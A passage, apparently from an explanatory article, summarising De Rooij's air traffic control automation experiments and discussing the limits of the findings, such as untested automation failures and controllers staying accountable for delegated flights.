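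The last and most realistic experiment compared two ways of allocating flights, one based on these interactions and a simpler one based on traffic flows. The controllers preferred the first, which was also slightly more efficient. De Rooij concluded that the automation should be able to issue the same instructions as a controller and should follow the same agreements with neighbouring centres.

These results show that professional controllers can work alongside such a system in a simulator, but not that they would notice if it failed. De Rooij excluded automation failures from the research, and the simulated aircraft always obeyed instructions.

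The controller also kept final responsibility for every flight, including the delegated ones. Delegating a whole flight removes the confusion of two agents working on it together, but one agent still acts while another is accountable. A controller who had delegated 12 flights would still have to monitor all 12 unless the service provider or the maker of the automation became accountable for them.
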